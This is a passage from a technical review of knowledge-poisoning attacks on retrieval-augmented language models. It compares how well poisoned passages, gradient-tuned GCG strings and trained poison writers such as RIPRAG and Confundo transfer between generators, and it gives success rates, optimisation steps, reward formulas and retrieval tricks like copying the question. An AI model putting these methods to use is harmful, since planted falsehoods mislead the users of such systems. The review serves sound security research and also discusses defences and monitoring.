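Another experiment lets us estimate *s* with only one crafting model. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions of CorruptRAG, the fixed template and GPT-4o-mini's rewrite of it, on four OpenAI generators. GPT-4o-mini was one of the four, so the rewrite was tested on the model that wrote it and on three others.

The template has no crafting model and cannot have a same-model advantage. It therefore shows how easily each generator accepts this kind of claim in general. In the notation of the additive formula, subtracting the template's ASR from the rewrite's removes the term for the generator:

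$$A(c,v) - A(\text{template},v) = w_c - w_{\text{template}} + s\cdot\mathbf{1}\{c=v\}$$

The first two terms on the right are the same for every generator. If GPT-4o-mini is especially responsive to its own prose, the difference should be larger for GPT-4o-mini than for the others. The means over the three datasets are:

| Generator | Template | Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
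| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 96.0% | +0.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 89.7% | 91.3% | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 87.3% | +1.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 95.0% | 93.0% | −2.0 |
| Mean of the last three | 90.2% | 90.6% | +0.3 |

The success rates of the rewritten text and the template differ by a third of a percentage point, both for the matching generator and on average for the other three, so the estimate of *s*, the same-model advantage, is zero. The rewritten text succeeded 5.4 points more often against GPT-4o-mini than against the other generators. On its own, that would look like a same-model advantage, but the template showed the same gap, so GPT-4o-mini is easier to mislead with this argument in either wording.

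The estimate of *s* is imprecise. Each generator's mean is based on 300 questions, which gives a 95% margin of about four points either way if the figures are treated as independent. The true margin may be smaller because Zhang and colleagues used the same questions in every cell.

All four generators are also from OpenAI. If models from one developer share training data and methods, GPT-4o-mini's prose might suit all of them, and that advantage would cancel out in the subtraction. PoisonedRAG includes generators from other developers, and GPT-4's poison did no better against its two OpenAI generators (93.5% on average) than against the other six (94.1%).

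The method also needs a baseline with the same content as the model-written text. Zhang and colleagues' injected instruction would be a poor baseline. GPT-4o-mini followed it on 89% of questions and the other three models on 77%, a much larger gap than for either version of CorruptRAG. Using it would produce a same-model disadvantage of almost seven points, but only because GPT-4o-mini follows planted instructions more readily.

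### Why the writer matters so little

A generator can answer from what it learned in training or from the texts in its context. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a knowledge conflict. RAG is useful only if the generator usually follows the context when they conflict. If it rejected every text that contradicted its training, it could never report that a company had since changed its chief executive.

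Operators often reinforce the generator's reliance on retrieved texts in their instructions. Zou and colleagues, for instance, use a system prompt that instructs the generator to answer from the supplied texts and does not ask it to compare them with what it learned in training. Any model that follows such an instruction well will repeat a clearly stated falsehood, and all capable generators can do this.

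Misleading the generator is therefore easy when the context contains only poisoned text. The text must contain a sentence that answers the question, and a generator can read that sentence whichever model wrote it. In PoisonedRAG, the details of the text made little difference. Changing the requested length left the ASR about the same, and moving the question from the front of the text to the end changed it by −1, −3 and +3 points on the three datasets. The success of CorruptRAG's template is stronger evidence that style matters little, because those texts don't have any model's style.

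A second kind of conflict arises when the retriever returns true texts alongside the poison. Generators differ more in how often they repeat the false claim in this case than when no retrieved text contradicts it. With five poison texts per question and five texts retrieved, the attack success rates for the eight generators in PoisonedRAG were within nine points of each other on Natural Questions. When Zhang and colleagues planted only one of PoisonedRAG's texts per question, the rates for their four generators ranged from 52% to 69% on the same dataset and from 60% to 83% on HotpotQA, even though all four came from one developer.

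If a generator is more easily misled by its own prose than by another model's, the difference should be clearest in such contested cases. The PoisonedRAG grid is a weak test of this because five planted texts push nearly every result towards the maximum.

### Whether generators favour their own text

Language models used as judges sometimes rate their own output above that of other models. A generator might similarly be more likely to accept a passage that resembles its own writing. If so, an attacker who writes with the victim's model would have an advantage, but the results above are too coarse to detect it.

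The analogy with judging is imperfect. A judge compares the quality of two texts, while a generator looks for an answer to a question, and style need not affect that search. Style could still determine which answer the generator picks when two texts disagree and nothing better separates them.

The generator's preferences also matter. Most of the clean texts in these databases come from Wikipedia or other websites, so a generator that preferred model-written prose in general would favour poison from any crafting model. That would be a reason to use a language model, but not the victim's in particular. Only a generator's preference for its own prose over another model's would count towards *s*.

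PaLM 2 showed no such preference between its own passages and GPT-4's, and GPT-4o-mini showed none in the CorruptRAG comparison. However, neither experiment tested a plain false claim from the victim's own model against several true texts. In the first, poison filled most of the context. In the second, the poison included a claim that the correct answer was outdated, which gave the generator a reason to ignore the other texts regardless of style.

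Zhang and colleagues tested a single PoisonedRAG text against four generators, a setup suitable for testing whether one model's false prose misleads another. Averaged over the three datasets, the text succeeded on 74% of questions against GPT-4o-mini and 60% against the other three generators. They say only that "an LLM" writes the text for this attack, so we can't tell which of the generators, if any, also wrote it. If GPT-4o-mini did, part of the 14-point gap could be due to a preference for its own prose.

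The estimated same-model advantage depends on which other attack is used to measure GPT-4o-mini's general susceptibility. GPT-4o-mini was 12 points more susceptible than the others to the injected instruction, which would leave about two points for a same-model advantage. It was five points more susceptible to CorruptRAG's template, which would leave about eight, but the template's success rates are already above 85%, so they have less room to differ. If another model wrote the PoisonedRAG texts, GPT-4o-mini's results show only that it is easy to mislead. A modest preference for its own text remains possible when an attacker can plant only one plain assertion.

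### Where poison fails

The failures also suggest that the match between models is a minor factor. In some, the poison never reaches the generator, which explains part of Llama-2-7B's loss on MS-MARCO. In others it does, but true texts outweigh it. Zou and colleagues varied the number of poison texts among the five in the context and found a very high ASR when more than three were poison. They suspect that with three or fewer, the generator could still take the correct answer from the clean texts.

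String matching did not find the target answer in GPT-4's responses to 7% of HotpotQA questions, even though poisoned text filled nearly the whole context. GPT-4 may have relied on its own knowledge, said that it did not know, or worded the target answer differently.

String matching can also hide failed attacks, because it counts replies as successes even when they mention the target answer only to reject it. This probably explains some of the drop in success rates under hand scoring, which was five points for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Natural Questions. With the tuned version of the attack, the drop was six points for GPT-4 and eight for Vicuna-7B. This error is as large as any same-model advantage these experiments could plausibly reveal, and it differs between generators.

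A poison text can also include facts that disprove its false answer. Lv and colleagues print an example written for the question of whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. The text gives their birth years as 1859 and 1933, then concludes that Lively was born first. It worked on the system under attack, but a generator that compared the two dates would have answered correctly no matter which model wrote the passage.

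CorruptRAG also includes the correct answer but labels it as outdated, so the generator cannot detect the falsehood from the text alone. A true detail may therefore weaken the poison or not, depending on how the text uses it. A crafting model that writes consistent falsehoods should be more effective against any careful reader, and this advantage reflects general writing ability.

Changes to how the system handles retrieved texts had a larger effect than most changes of writer. Zou and colleagues tested Self-RAG, which trains a model to assess the retrieved texts and its own output, and CRAG, which adds a separate model to judge whether the texts are relevant. The retriever returned as much poisoned text as before, but the mean ASR fell from 96% to 79% with Self-RAG and 76% with CRAG. Replacing GPT-4 with the weakest writer, Llama-2-7B, lowered it by only seven points. Against an agent, a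 system that decides when to search and when to answer, the same attack succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of the questions in the three datasets.

### Newer generators

Lv and colleagues reran PoisonedRAG as a baseline for their own attack, RIPRAG. They used four newer generators, two of which, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, date from 2025. They retrieved ten texts per question and planted either one or three.

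In the preprint, Lv and colleagues used two retrieval set-ups. In the simpler one, the retriever from the original experiments selects ten times as many candidates as needed, and a reranker picks the final ten. The more complex one combines two retrievers and a reranker. The cells give the attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, in that order.

| Generator | Simple retrieval, three texts | Simple retrieval, one text | Complex retrieval, one text |
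|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 48 / 71 / 39% | 35 / 54 / 23% | 29 / 53 / 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 / 75 / 48% | 32 / 51 / 25% | 32 / 55 / 22% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 60 / 82 / 62% | 46 / 60 / 35% | 39 / 59 / 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 39 / 65 / 32% | 26 / 43 / 17% | 23 / 39 / 15% |

All of these figures are lower than those in the original experiments, most of them much lower, but the attacker's share of the context also fell, from as much as 100% to at most 30% or 10%.

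The 41% that Zou and colleagues measured for PaLM 2 on HotpotQA, when about a tenth of its 50 texts were poison, is a rough control. Lv and colleagues measured between 43% and 60% on the same dataset with one poison text in ten and simple retrieval. PaLM 2, the older generator, was slightly harder to mislead at a similar share of poison, but it also had many more clean texts to draw on, so this does not show that newer models are easier to mislead. It does suggest that diluting the poison accounts for much of the drop.

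The results within Lv and colleagues' experiment support the same conclusion. When the attacker planted three texts, the attack succeeded more often against Qwen3-8B than against the older GLM4-9B, but less often than against InternLM2.5-7B, which is also older. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, by far the largest of the four, had the lowest ASR in every column and on every dataset, and InternLM2.5-7B had the highest. This consistent order indicates that some generators are generally harder to mislead than others, but release date does not predict which.

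Zhurekbay and colleagues tested newer OpenAI generators on Natural Questions, with one PoisonedRAG text per question against four competing texts. The ASR was 49% for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and between 46% and 55% for the three GPT-5 models. Two years of development barely changed how often a plain false claim succeeded.

The effect of reasoning is less clear. The GPT-5 models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp can all reason before answering, but the published figures do not separate replies with reasoning from replies without it. Reasoning should help when a passage contradicts itself, as in the example of the two birth dates. It may help little when a passage is consistent and the generator has no independent evidence, because careful reasoning from a false premise still leads to the false answer.

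These newer results do not measure the same-model advantage, because neither group names the model that wrote its PoisonedRAG texts. Lu and colleagues do name the model that wrote ToxicRAG's poisoned texts, but the victim's generator was always a different model.

Another of Lv and colleagues' baselines gives an idea of how much an attacker might gain by testing poison on the victim's model. In this attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites the text and learns after each attempt whether it worked on the victim's system. With one planted text and simple retrieval, the attack's mean ASR was 43% for GLM4-9B, 56% for Qwen3-8B and 58% for InternLM2.5-7B, compared with 37%, 36% and 47% for PoisonedRAG. With three planted texts, the gain was only one to six points.

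This attacker tests the text against the whole system, including the clean texts that the retriever returns. Someone who only rents the same generator has to guess those texts and would presumably gain less. The comparison is loose because the two attacks may have used different writers. Still, the 20-point gain for Qwen3-8B shows that feedback from the victim can help an attacker who has only one text. Testing on a private copy of the victim's model might produce some of that gain.

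None of these experiments covers all four cells for even one pair of models. A simple test would do so. Two current models would each write poison for the same questions and target answers, and each would then answer the questions once with each set in its knowledge database. Planting one text per question would keep the ASR well below 100%, leaving room for an advantage to appear. However, the statistical error is greatest near 50%, and 100 questions would give *s* a margin of about ten points either way. With 400 questions, the margin would be about five points, and the test would take 1,600 answers.

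## Poison optimised on a substitute model

Fluent false prose works about as well on other models as on the one that wrote it. An attacker can also adjust a text token by token until a substitute model gives the target answer, and the choice of substitute then matters far more. In one experiment, poison was tuned by gradient search on each of two models and tested against both. It succeeded on about 90% of questions against the model used for tuning and on 41% against the other. Tuning methods that keep the text readable seem to lose much less effectiveness on other models, and one attack avoids the problem by training on the victim system itself.

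### How gradient search tunes a text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a method for finding a string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen output. Andy Zou and colleagues, a different group from the one behind PoisonedRAG, introduced it in 2023 to make chat models comply with harmful requests. To use it for poisoning, the attacker adds a short string to a false passage and measures how far the substitute model is from giving the target answer:

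$$L_{gen} = -\log P(T \mid Q, D_{ret};\,\theta_{gen})$$

Here $T$ is the target answer, $Q$ the question, $D_{ret}$ the set of retrieved texts and $\theta_{gen}$ the model's weights. A lower loss means that the model is more likely to give the target answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-GCG*, adapted the search to RAG systems. In outline, each round has four steps:

1. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for every position in the string. This estimates how much the loss would change if a different token stood there.
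2. From the most promising tokens for each position, the attacker assembles a batch of altered strings.
3. The attacker runs the model on each altered string to get its true loss, since the gradient is only an estimate.
4. The attacker keeps the string with the lowest loss and starts again from it.

Wang and colleagues tuned 32 tokens over 64 rounds with 128 candidates per round, or about 8,000 candidate strings for each planted text. The loss has no term for readability. Their printed example opens with a jumble of word fragments, programming terms and place names, followed by the question and an ordinary false passage.

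A string found this way can depend on the substitute model's tokeniser and weights. Another model's tokeniser may split the same characters at different points, producing a different sequence of tokens from the one the attacker tuned. The other model also has different weights, and the search selects only for combinations that lower the loss under the substitute's weights. Tokenisers split readable sentences differently too, but every capable model has learned in training what those sentences mean, while a jumble of fragments has no such shared meaning.

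The tokeniser problem arises even within a single RAG system, because the retriever and the generator have different vocabularies. To combine the two models' gradients, Wang and colleagues trained a small network on the tokens the vocabularies share, and used it to translate the retriever's gradients into the generator's vocabulary. They then spread those gradients over individual characters and regrouped them along the generator's token boundaries. Preparing the translation takes about two hours on one graphics card for each pair of models.

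### A baseline that never reached the generator

Zou and colleagues used GCG as a baseline for PoisonedRAG. They tuned strings on Vicuna-7B, planted them in a system whose generator was PaLM 2, and measured an ASR of 1% to 2%. None of the strings reached the top five retrieved texts, so PaLM 2 never received them, and the low ASR doesn't show that optimised poison fails to transfer between models. The result would have been about the same if the victim had run Vicuna-7B. The few successes must have come from questions on which PaLM 2 produced the target answer without the poison.

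The baseline therefore shows that a bare GCG string fails the retrieval condition, but it does not test the generation condition. To get the tuned string retrieved, Wang and colleagues put it in front of the target question and one of PoisonedRAG's readable passages. The retriever returned 72% to 100% of these texts, depending on the dataset and retriever. When the victim used the generator the attacker had tuned on, plain GCG reached an ASR of 67% to 99%.

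### Joint-GCG on a different generator

Plain GCG tunes the string for the generator alone and can push the text down the retriever's ranking. Joint-GCG adds the ranking to the loss:

$$L_{joint} = (1-\alpha)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{d_p \in D_{ret}\}\cdot L_{gen} + \alpha \cdot L_{ret}$$

The poison text is $d_p$, and $L_{ret}$ is the negative of its cosine similarity to the question. The generator's term counts only when the retriever returns the poison text. In the peer-reviewed version, Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to give the retriever more weight when the poison text has little or no lead over the best clean text, and less when the lead is large.

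During tuning, the attacker has the full parameters of a retriever and a generator and can see which clean texts the retriever returns. The attacker plants one text per question, and the retriever returns five texts. Wang and colleagues tuned poison on Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, two open-weight models from 2024, and tested each set on both models, using 100 MS-MARCO questions and a retriever called BGE. They also tested LIAR, an earlier attack that alternates between tuning one part of the planted text for the retriever and another for the generator.

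| Attack | Tuned and tested on Llama3 | Tuned and tested on Qwen2 | Tuned on Llama3, tested on Qwen2 | Tuned on Qwen2, tested on Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCG | 68% | 67% | 33% | 29% |
| LIAR | 84% | 92% | 35% | 41% |
| Joint-GCG | 87% | 92% | 41% | 41% |

The same passages without a tuned string succeeded on 31% of questions against Llama3 and 27% against Qwen2.

These four cells are enough to calculate the same-model advantage directly, with the model used for tuning in the role of the crafting model. For Joint-GCG it is

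$$s = \frac{0.87 + 0.92 - 0.41 - 0.41}{2} = 0.485$$

or about 48 percentage points, with a margin of roughly eight points either way. It is 50 points for LIAR and 36 for plain GCG. In the CorruptRAG comparison of rewritten prose with a fixed template, the estimate was zero with a margin of about four points. The wording of ordinary false prose hardly depends on the reader, whereas a GCG string is mostly useful against the model that produced the gradients.

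Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as evidence that their poison transfers, because 41% is higher than 31% or 27%. Tuning on the victim's own generator raised the ASR by 56 points for Llama3 and 65 for Qwen2. Tuning on the other generator raised it about a fifth as much, by 10 and 14 points respectively.

Better retrieval may account for that fifth. BGE returned the untuned text for 70% of the questions and Joint-GCG's text for 99%. Dividing each ASR by the retrieval rate estimates how often the text succeeds once retrieved. Against Llama3, this is 44% for untuned text and 41% for poison tuned on Qwen2. Against Qwen2, it is 39% for untuned text and 41% for poison tuned on Llama3. These estimates suggest that the string made BGE more likely to return the text, but did not make the returned text more effective against a generator it was not tuned on. The other two attacks suggest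 the same, with estimated success rates of 35% to 45% for retrieved text.

Wang and colleagues ran the transfer test with BGE, which often missed the untuned MS-MARCO texts, so tuning had plenty of room to improve their ranking. Contriever, the other retriever in the study, already returned 98% of them. If the test had used Contriever, the gain on an unfamiliar generator might have been close to zero.

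In their introduction, Wang and colleagues claim an ASR of up to 57% on unseen generators, but no result in the transfer test is that high. The rate is 41% for both open-weight models and lower for GPT-4o, the only commercial generator in the test. Against GPT-4o, Joint-GCG's poison raised the rate by two percentage points over the untuned text. They present this as a gain that earlier attacks did not achieve. But if the retriever also returned about 40% more of the poison texts, as it did for the open-weight models, the gain should have been larger unless the untuned text succeeded on fewer than about 5% of questions. Above that rate, the tuned text must have been less likely to succeed each time GPT-4o received it.

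### Tuning to the surrounding texts

A tuned string is fitted to the other texts in the context as well as to the model, because $L_{gen}$ depends on everything the generator reads. In the main experiments, the attacker could see the clean texts that would appear beside the poison. To test an attacker without that knowledge, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to generate ten passages per question and tuned the poison with those instead of the real ones. The attacker still had the victim's exact generator and retriever.

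| How the attacker tuned the text | ASR against Llama3 | ASR against Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 31% | 27% |
| On the other generator, with the real clean texts | 41% | 41% |
| On the victim's generator, with invented texts | 41% | 37% |
| On the victim's generator, with the real clean texts | 87% | 92% |

These figures are again for MS-MARCO and BGE. Guessing the surrounding texts reduced the ASR about as much as tuning on the wrong generator did. With Contriever, where retrieval was near 100% throughout, poison tuned with invented surrounding texts had an ASR of 62% against Llama3 and 58% against Qwen2, compared with 51% and 49% for untuned text. Tuning on the victim's exact generator without knowing its context therefore raised the ASR by about ten points, compared with more than 40 when the attacker knew both.

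This matters for attackers who download the same model as their victim, because they still compute gradients on a different input from the one the victim's model will receive. Wang and colleagues reply that many RAG systems cite their sources, so an attacker can often read the retrieved texts by asking the target question. That is much less conspicuous than thousands of practice attempts, but the attacker must still query the victim's system, and the retrieved texts could change before the poison takes effect.

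### The wider dispute over adversarial strings

Researchers disagreed about whether GCG strings transfer between models before they applied GCG to RAG systems. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues reported that strings tuned on open-weight Vicuna models could also make commercial chatbots produce harmful content. The strings worked best on OpenAI's models, and Zou and colleagues suggested this was because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy disputed that such strings transfer in general. They tested them on 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent.

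Part of the disagreement is about what counts as transfer. If a company expected no string to get past its model's refusals, one that does so a fifth of the time is a serious finding, even if it works every time on the model used for tuning. Someone choosing a substitute model cares more about how much of the original effect survives. Joint-GCG's poison does transfer in the sense that its ASR on an unfamiliar generator is higher than that of untuned text, but it keeps only about a fifth of the gain from tuning.

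Results on harmful requests also may not carry over to poisoning. A string that defeats a refusal has to make the model comply, and many different replies count as success, whereas a poison string has to produce one particular false answer while other retrieved texts support the true one. The false passage beside the string already makes any generator much more likely to give that answer, so the string can add less.

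The Joint-GCG results support the sceptics on RAG poisoning, although they come from two small models from different developers. Poison could transfer better between closely related models, such as two versions of the same one, or when the attacker tunes a single string on several substitutes at once, but the experiments include neither case.

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later used Joint-GCG as a baseline against newer generators, including Qwen3 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Joint-GCG's ASR varied by up to about ten points between generators. The gap would probably have been closer to the 50 points in the earlier test if one of them had been the generator used for tuning. The small spread suggests that most of Joint-GCG's success on unfamiliar models comes from the readable passage.

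### Readable text tuned on small models

*Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack called TPARAG, which restricts the search to words that make sense in context. A small open-weight model rewrites each clean passage that the retriever would return, replacing details so that the passage no longer supports the correct answer. At each position, the attacker records the other tokens to which the model gave a high probability. If the answer is a date, for example, the attacker swaps dates in the passage for recorded alternatives. The attacker then discards versions that are too unlike the question and keeps the one that makes the small model least likely to give the correct answer. Because every replacement had a high probability at its position, the text should remain close to normal prose.

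Li and colleagues tested the attack on a system that uses GPT-4o as the generator. Outsiders cannot tune poison on GPT-4o's weights. The study's ASR counts passages that outrank the clean ones and lower the probability of the correct answer, rather than how often GPT-4o gave a target answer. The table therefore gives a more informative measure, the share of questions that GPT-4o still answered correctly when the attacker did not know the retriever. It covers three sets of factual questions, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

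| Crafting model | TPARAG | PoisonedRAG with the same crafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68 / 78 / 48% | 66 / 77 / 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65 / 56 / 28% | 74 / 91 / 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 45 / 58 / 7% | 72 / 77 / 38% |
| Gemma2-9B | 55 / 68 / 32% | 50 / 69 / 24% |

Without poison, GPT-4o answered 82%, 97% and 92% correctly. Poison optimised on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters thus considerably lowered the accuracy of a much larger one. Tuning helped less consistently than the paper claims. TPARAG beat PoisonedRAG in seven of the twelve comparisons, winning all six with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B but losing five of the six with the other two models. TPARAG also has the easier task, since any wrong answer or refusal counts as a success, while PoisonedRAG aims for a specific false answer.

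The lowest figures should also be compared with GPT-4o's accuracy without retrieved texts, which was 67% on Natural Questions and 70% on PopQA. An attack that leaves accuracy at 68% on Natural Questions has done no more damage than switching off retrieval. Mistral-7B's poison, which reduced accuracy on PopQA to 7%, clearly overrode correct answers that GPT-4o would have given without retrieval.

None of the four crafting models matched the victim, but the choice among them still changed the share of correct answers on PopQA by 41 points. Mistral-7B produced the most effective poison for TPARAG on two of the three datasets, while Gemma2-9B did so for PoisonedRAG on all three. An attacker who cannot test on the victim would have trouble predicting which model works best for either attack.

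### Tuning the retrieval and leaving the falsehood alone

*RefineRAG* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) handles the two conditions, producing the target answer and being retrieved, in separate steps. The attacker uses DeepSeek-V3 to write candidate passages and a small Llama model to check that each one produces the target answer. The attacker then replaces individual words to bring the passage closer to the question in a substitute retriever's embedding space. BERT, a model that predicts missing words, supplies the possible replacements, and the attacker leaves the keywords of the question and the false answer unchanged. This tuning does not use a generator's gradients.

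With five planted texts per question and five retrieved, the attack had these success rates:

| Generator | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 90% | 83% |
| Vicuna-7B | 85% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Max | 81% | 73% |

The range of 81% to 92% applies only to Natural Questions, and the range on MS-MARCO is 73% to 83%. DeepSeek-V3 is one of the six generators and also wrote the poison, so its results don't show transfer between models. Its 92% on Natural Questions is seven points above the mean of the other five, but its 78% on MS-MARCO is level with their mean. Llama-2-7B, which is closely related to the model that checked the passages and perhaps identical to it, has the highest average over both datasets. These differences could arise because poison works slightly better against a model used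 to make it, or because some generators are easier to mislead. Differences of a few points are also within the sampling error for 100 questions.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the writer in RefineRAG with Qwen3-Max. On Natural Questions, the ASR fell from 90% to 85% against Llama-2-7B and from 85% to 82% against Vicuna-7B. On MS-MARCO, it stayed the same against Llama-2-7B and rose two percentage points against Vicuna-7B. They did not test Qwen3-Max's poison on Qwen3-Max or DeepSeek-V3, which would show whether either model is especially vulnerable to its own text.

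Most of RefineRAG's success comes from its prose. Adding the word replacements raised its success rate on Natural Questions from 86% to 90% for one of the two smaller victims and from 82% to 85% for the other. The comparison with PoisonedRAG exaggerates the improvement. RefineRAG reports only 54% for PoisonedRAG against Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, where Zou and colleagues measured 97% with the same numbers of planted and retrieved texts. RefineRAG required a strict match with the target answer, while Zou and colleagues accepted any reply that contained it, which probably explains part of the gap.

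### Training a model to write poison

The attacks above tune each text separately. Confundo instead trains the crafting model, so that it can write poison for any question without a new search. Hu and colleagues started with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that wrote ineffective poison when they simply asked for it. During training, the model writes a passage, and an automatic score rewards it for four things:

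- closeness to the question, averaged over three retrievers;
- success in making a second, unchanged copy of Qwen3-0.6B give the target answer;
- continued success when the question is reworded or the passage is cut in two;
- fluent language.

The attacker never queries the victim system.

With one planted text per question and three texts retrieved, Confundo's ASR stayed between 86% and 92% across the generators that Hu and colleagues tested. These included other Qwen3 models, a DeepSeek model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from 2025. The main questions were about the Harry Potter books. On these, Qwen3-8B, which is from the same family as the crafting model, was no more vulnerable than Llama3-8B, which is from another developer. The ASR was 88% against both.

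The ASR did differ between generators when the system paraphrased both the question and the retrieved texts, falling to 83% with Qwen3-8B and 73% with Llama3-8B. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to the shared model family. But they tested only one generator from each family, so Qwen3-8B could equally be better at recovering a claim from reworded text, regardless of which model wrote it.

Confundo is the clearest case of poison tuned on a small model working against much larger ones. This may be because its training differs from gradient search. A GCG string has to work for only one question on one model, so it can depend on an accident of that model's weights. Confundo instead trains a writer that has to produce good passages for many questions, and the fluency score discourages odd strings. The passage in the printed example states the target answer three times in slightly different sentences.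 If a model with 0.6 billion parameters can understand a passage that plain, any larger model presumably can too.

Hu and colleagues' test without the generator score does not show how much that score contributes. The ASR fell to 9% and 6%, but the retrieval rate also fell to 5%, so the generators hardly ever read the poison. Low retrieval also explains the result for Zou and colleagues' GCG strings.

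The writer also succeeded on questions outside its training. A model trained on questions from NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, succeeded on 83% of its training questions and 74% of other NewsQA questions. A model trained only on Harry Potter questions reached 78% on those other NewsQA questions. Confundo's lead over rival attacks is harder to interpret, because Hu and colleagues hid the poison in longer documents, which the system cut into 128-token pieces. Only Confundo had been trained or tuned to handle this. AuthChain, the attack from *One Shot Dominance*, came second with 54% against Llama3-8B.

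### Learning from the victim's answers

RIPRAG also trains a small model to write poison, but part of the reward comes from the system under attack. Lv and colleagues combine the victim's response with a measure of how many words the text shares with the question:

$$R = \lambda\, r_{suc} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{sim}$$

The success reward $r_{suc}$ is 1 if the victim gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. The similarity reward $r_{sim}$ is 0 unless the target answer appears in the text. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two rewards. After each round of planting texts and querying the victim, training makes texts with above-average rewards more likely.

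The next table compares RIPRAG with PoisonedRAG when the attacker plants one text per question. Each figure is the mean ASR over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

| Generator | PoisonedRAG, simple retrieval | RIPRAG, simple retrieval | PoisonedRAG, complex retrieval | RIPRAG, complex retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 37% | 77% | 36% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 86% | 36% | 82% |
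| InternLM2.5-7B | 47% | 87% | 46% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29% | 43% | 26% | 52% |

The gains range from 14 to 58 points. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the hardest of the four models to mislead, both with ordinary prose and with text from a writer trained on DeepSeek's own answers.

Such gains could come from access to the victim or from a crafting model that training has made better in general. Lv and colleagues removed each reward in turn in a test with Qwen3-8B as the generator, three planted texts and simple retrieval. The figures are for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO:

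| Attack | ASR |
|---|---|
| RIPRAG | 72 / 82 / 78% |
| RIPRAG without the victim's success signal | 48 / 76 / 20% |
| RIPRAG without the similarity reward | 9 / 24 / 6% |
| PoisonedRAG | 52 / 75 / 48% |

Without the success signal, the trained writer did no better than PoisonedRAG on two datasets and much worse on MS-MARCO, so RIPRAG's whole lead in this test depended on the victim's answers. Training also needed the similarity reward, because when nearly every early attempt fails, the success signal is almost always zero and the writer can't learn from it. The similarity reward guides the writer until its attempts start to succeed.

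A substitute generator might also be able to supply the signal. Removing the victim's signal meant that training no longer rewarded the writer model for changing any generator's answer, and may simply have taught it to repeat the question's words. A fairer comparison would replace the victim's answers with those of a substitute generator. Confundo uses such a signal and reached 88% without querying the victim, although its datasets and retrieval settings are too different for a direct comparison with RIPRAG.

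The text that RIPRAG produces also suggests that the model learned a more general skill. The example in the paper repeats the question and states which answer it should receive, then gives the false passage. Lv and colleagues describe this as a prompt-injection technique that the model acquired in training, and it could well work on other generators. They do not report training the model on one victim and testing its poison on another, so it is unclear how much of what it learned applies only to the system it was trained against.

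### Rate limits and monitoring

Lv and colleagues concede that RIPRAG's hundreds to thousands of training rounds may be impractical on a system that limits queries. The speed at which the system adds new documents could be a tighter limit, because the attacker learns nothing from a round until the new text is in the knowledge database. A thousand rounds would take about six weeks if the operator adds documents once an hour, and almost three years if once a day. A wiki that indexes edits immediately does not have this protection.

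The training also leaves a recognisable pattern, in which someone keeps asking the same questions while new documents keep repeating their wording. An attacker could spread the questions over many accounts, but the documents would still accumulate in the database unless the attacker could delete them. No experiment has measured how RIPRAG performs with a small budget, such as 20 rounds, or how soon a monitor would notice it. The version without the success signal shows only how RIPRAG performs when the victim's answers are unavailable altogether.

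Blocking test queries to the victim does nothing against Confundo, RefineRAG or an attacker who writes a plain false passage, because none of them queries the victim while crafting the poison. An operator who successfully limits queries would push attackers towards substitute models. This would remove most of the benefit of tuning poison by gradient search, but much less of the benefit of tuning readable poison.

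## The retriever as a second unknown model

An attacker who guesses the victim's generator correctly still has to get the poison past the retriever, which often comes from a different developer. For a single poison text, the ASR is roughly

$$A \approx r \cdot g$$

where *r* is the share of target questions for which the retriever returns the text, and *g* is the share of those for which the generator then gives the target answer. Matching the crafting model to the generator can raise only *g*. The retriever has some influence on *g* too, because it also selects the clean texts that compete with the poison.

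### Copying the question

On all three datasets, Zou and colleagues measured the effect of adding a copy of the target question to PoisonedRAG's false text. Each cell gives the share of the five retrieved texts that were poison, followed by the ASR with PaLM 2 as the generator.

| Dataset | False prose alone | Question and false prose |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48 / 69% | 96 / 97% |
| HotpotQA | 99 / 100% | 100 / 99% |
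| MS-MARCO | 36 / 57% | 89 / 91% |

Copying the question raised the ASR by 28 points on Natural Questions and 34 on MS-MARCO, while replacing GPT-4 with the weakest crafting model lowered the mean ASR by only seven points. Copying the question made no difference on HotpotQA. Many HotpotQA questions name two people or works, and a passage that answers such a question has to repeat the names, which probably makes it stand out from the clean texts.

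Copying the question into the poisoned text works without knowledge of the retriever because retrievers rank texts by their similarity to the question. If one encoder handles both questions and texts and the system uses cosine similarity, a question's similarity to itself is 1, the highest possible value. Adding the false prose lowers the similarity, but not by much if it is about the same subject. With two different encoders or the dot product, a question may not be its own best match, although training still pulls questions towards texts that share their content.

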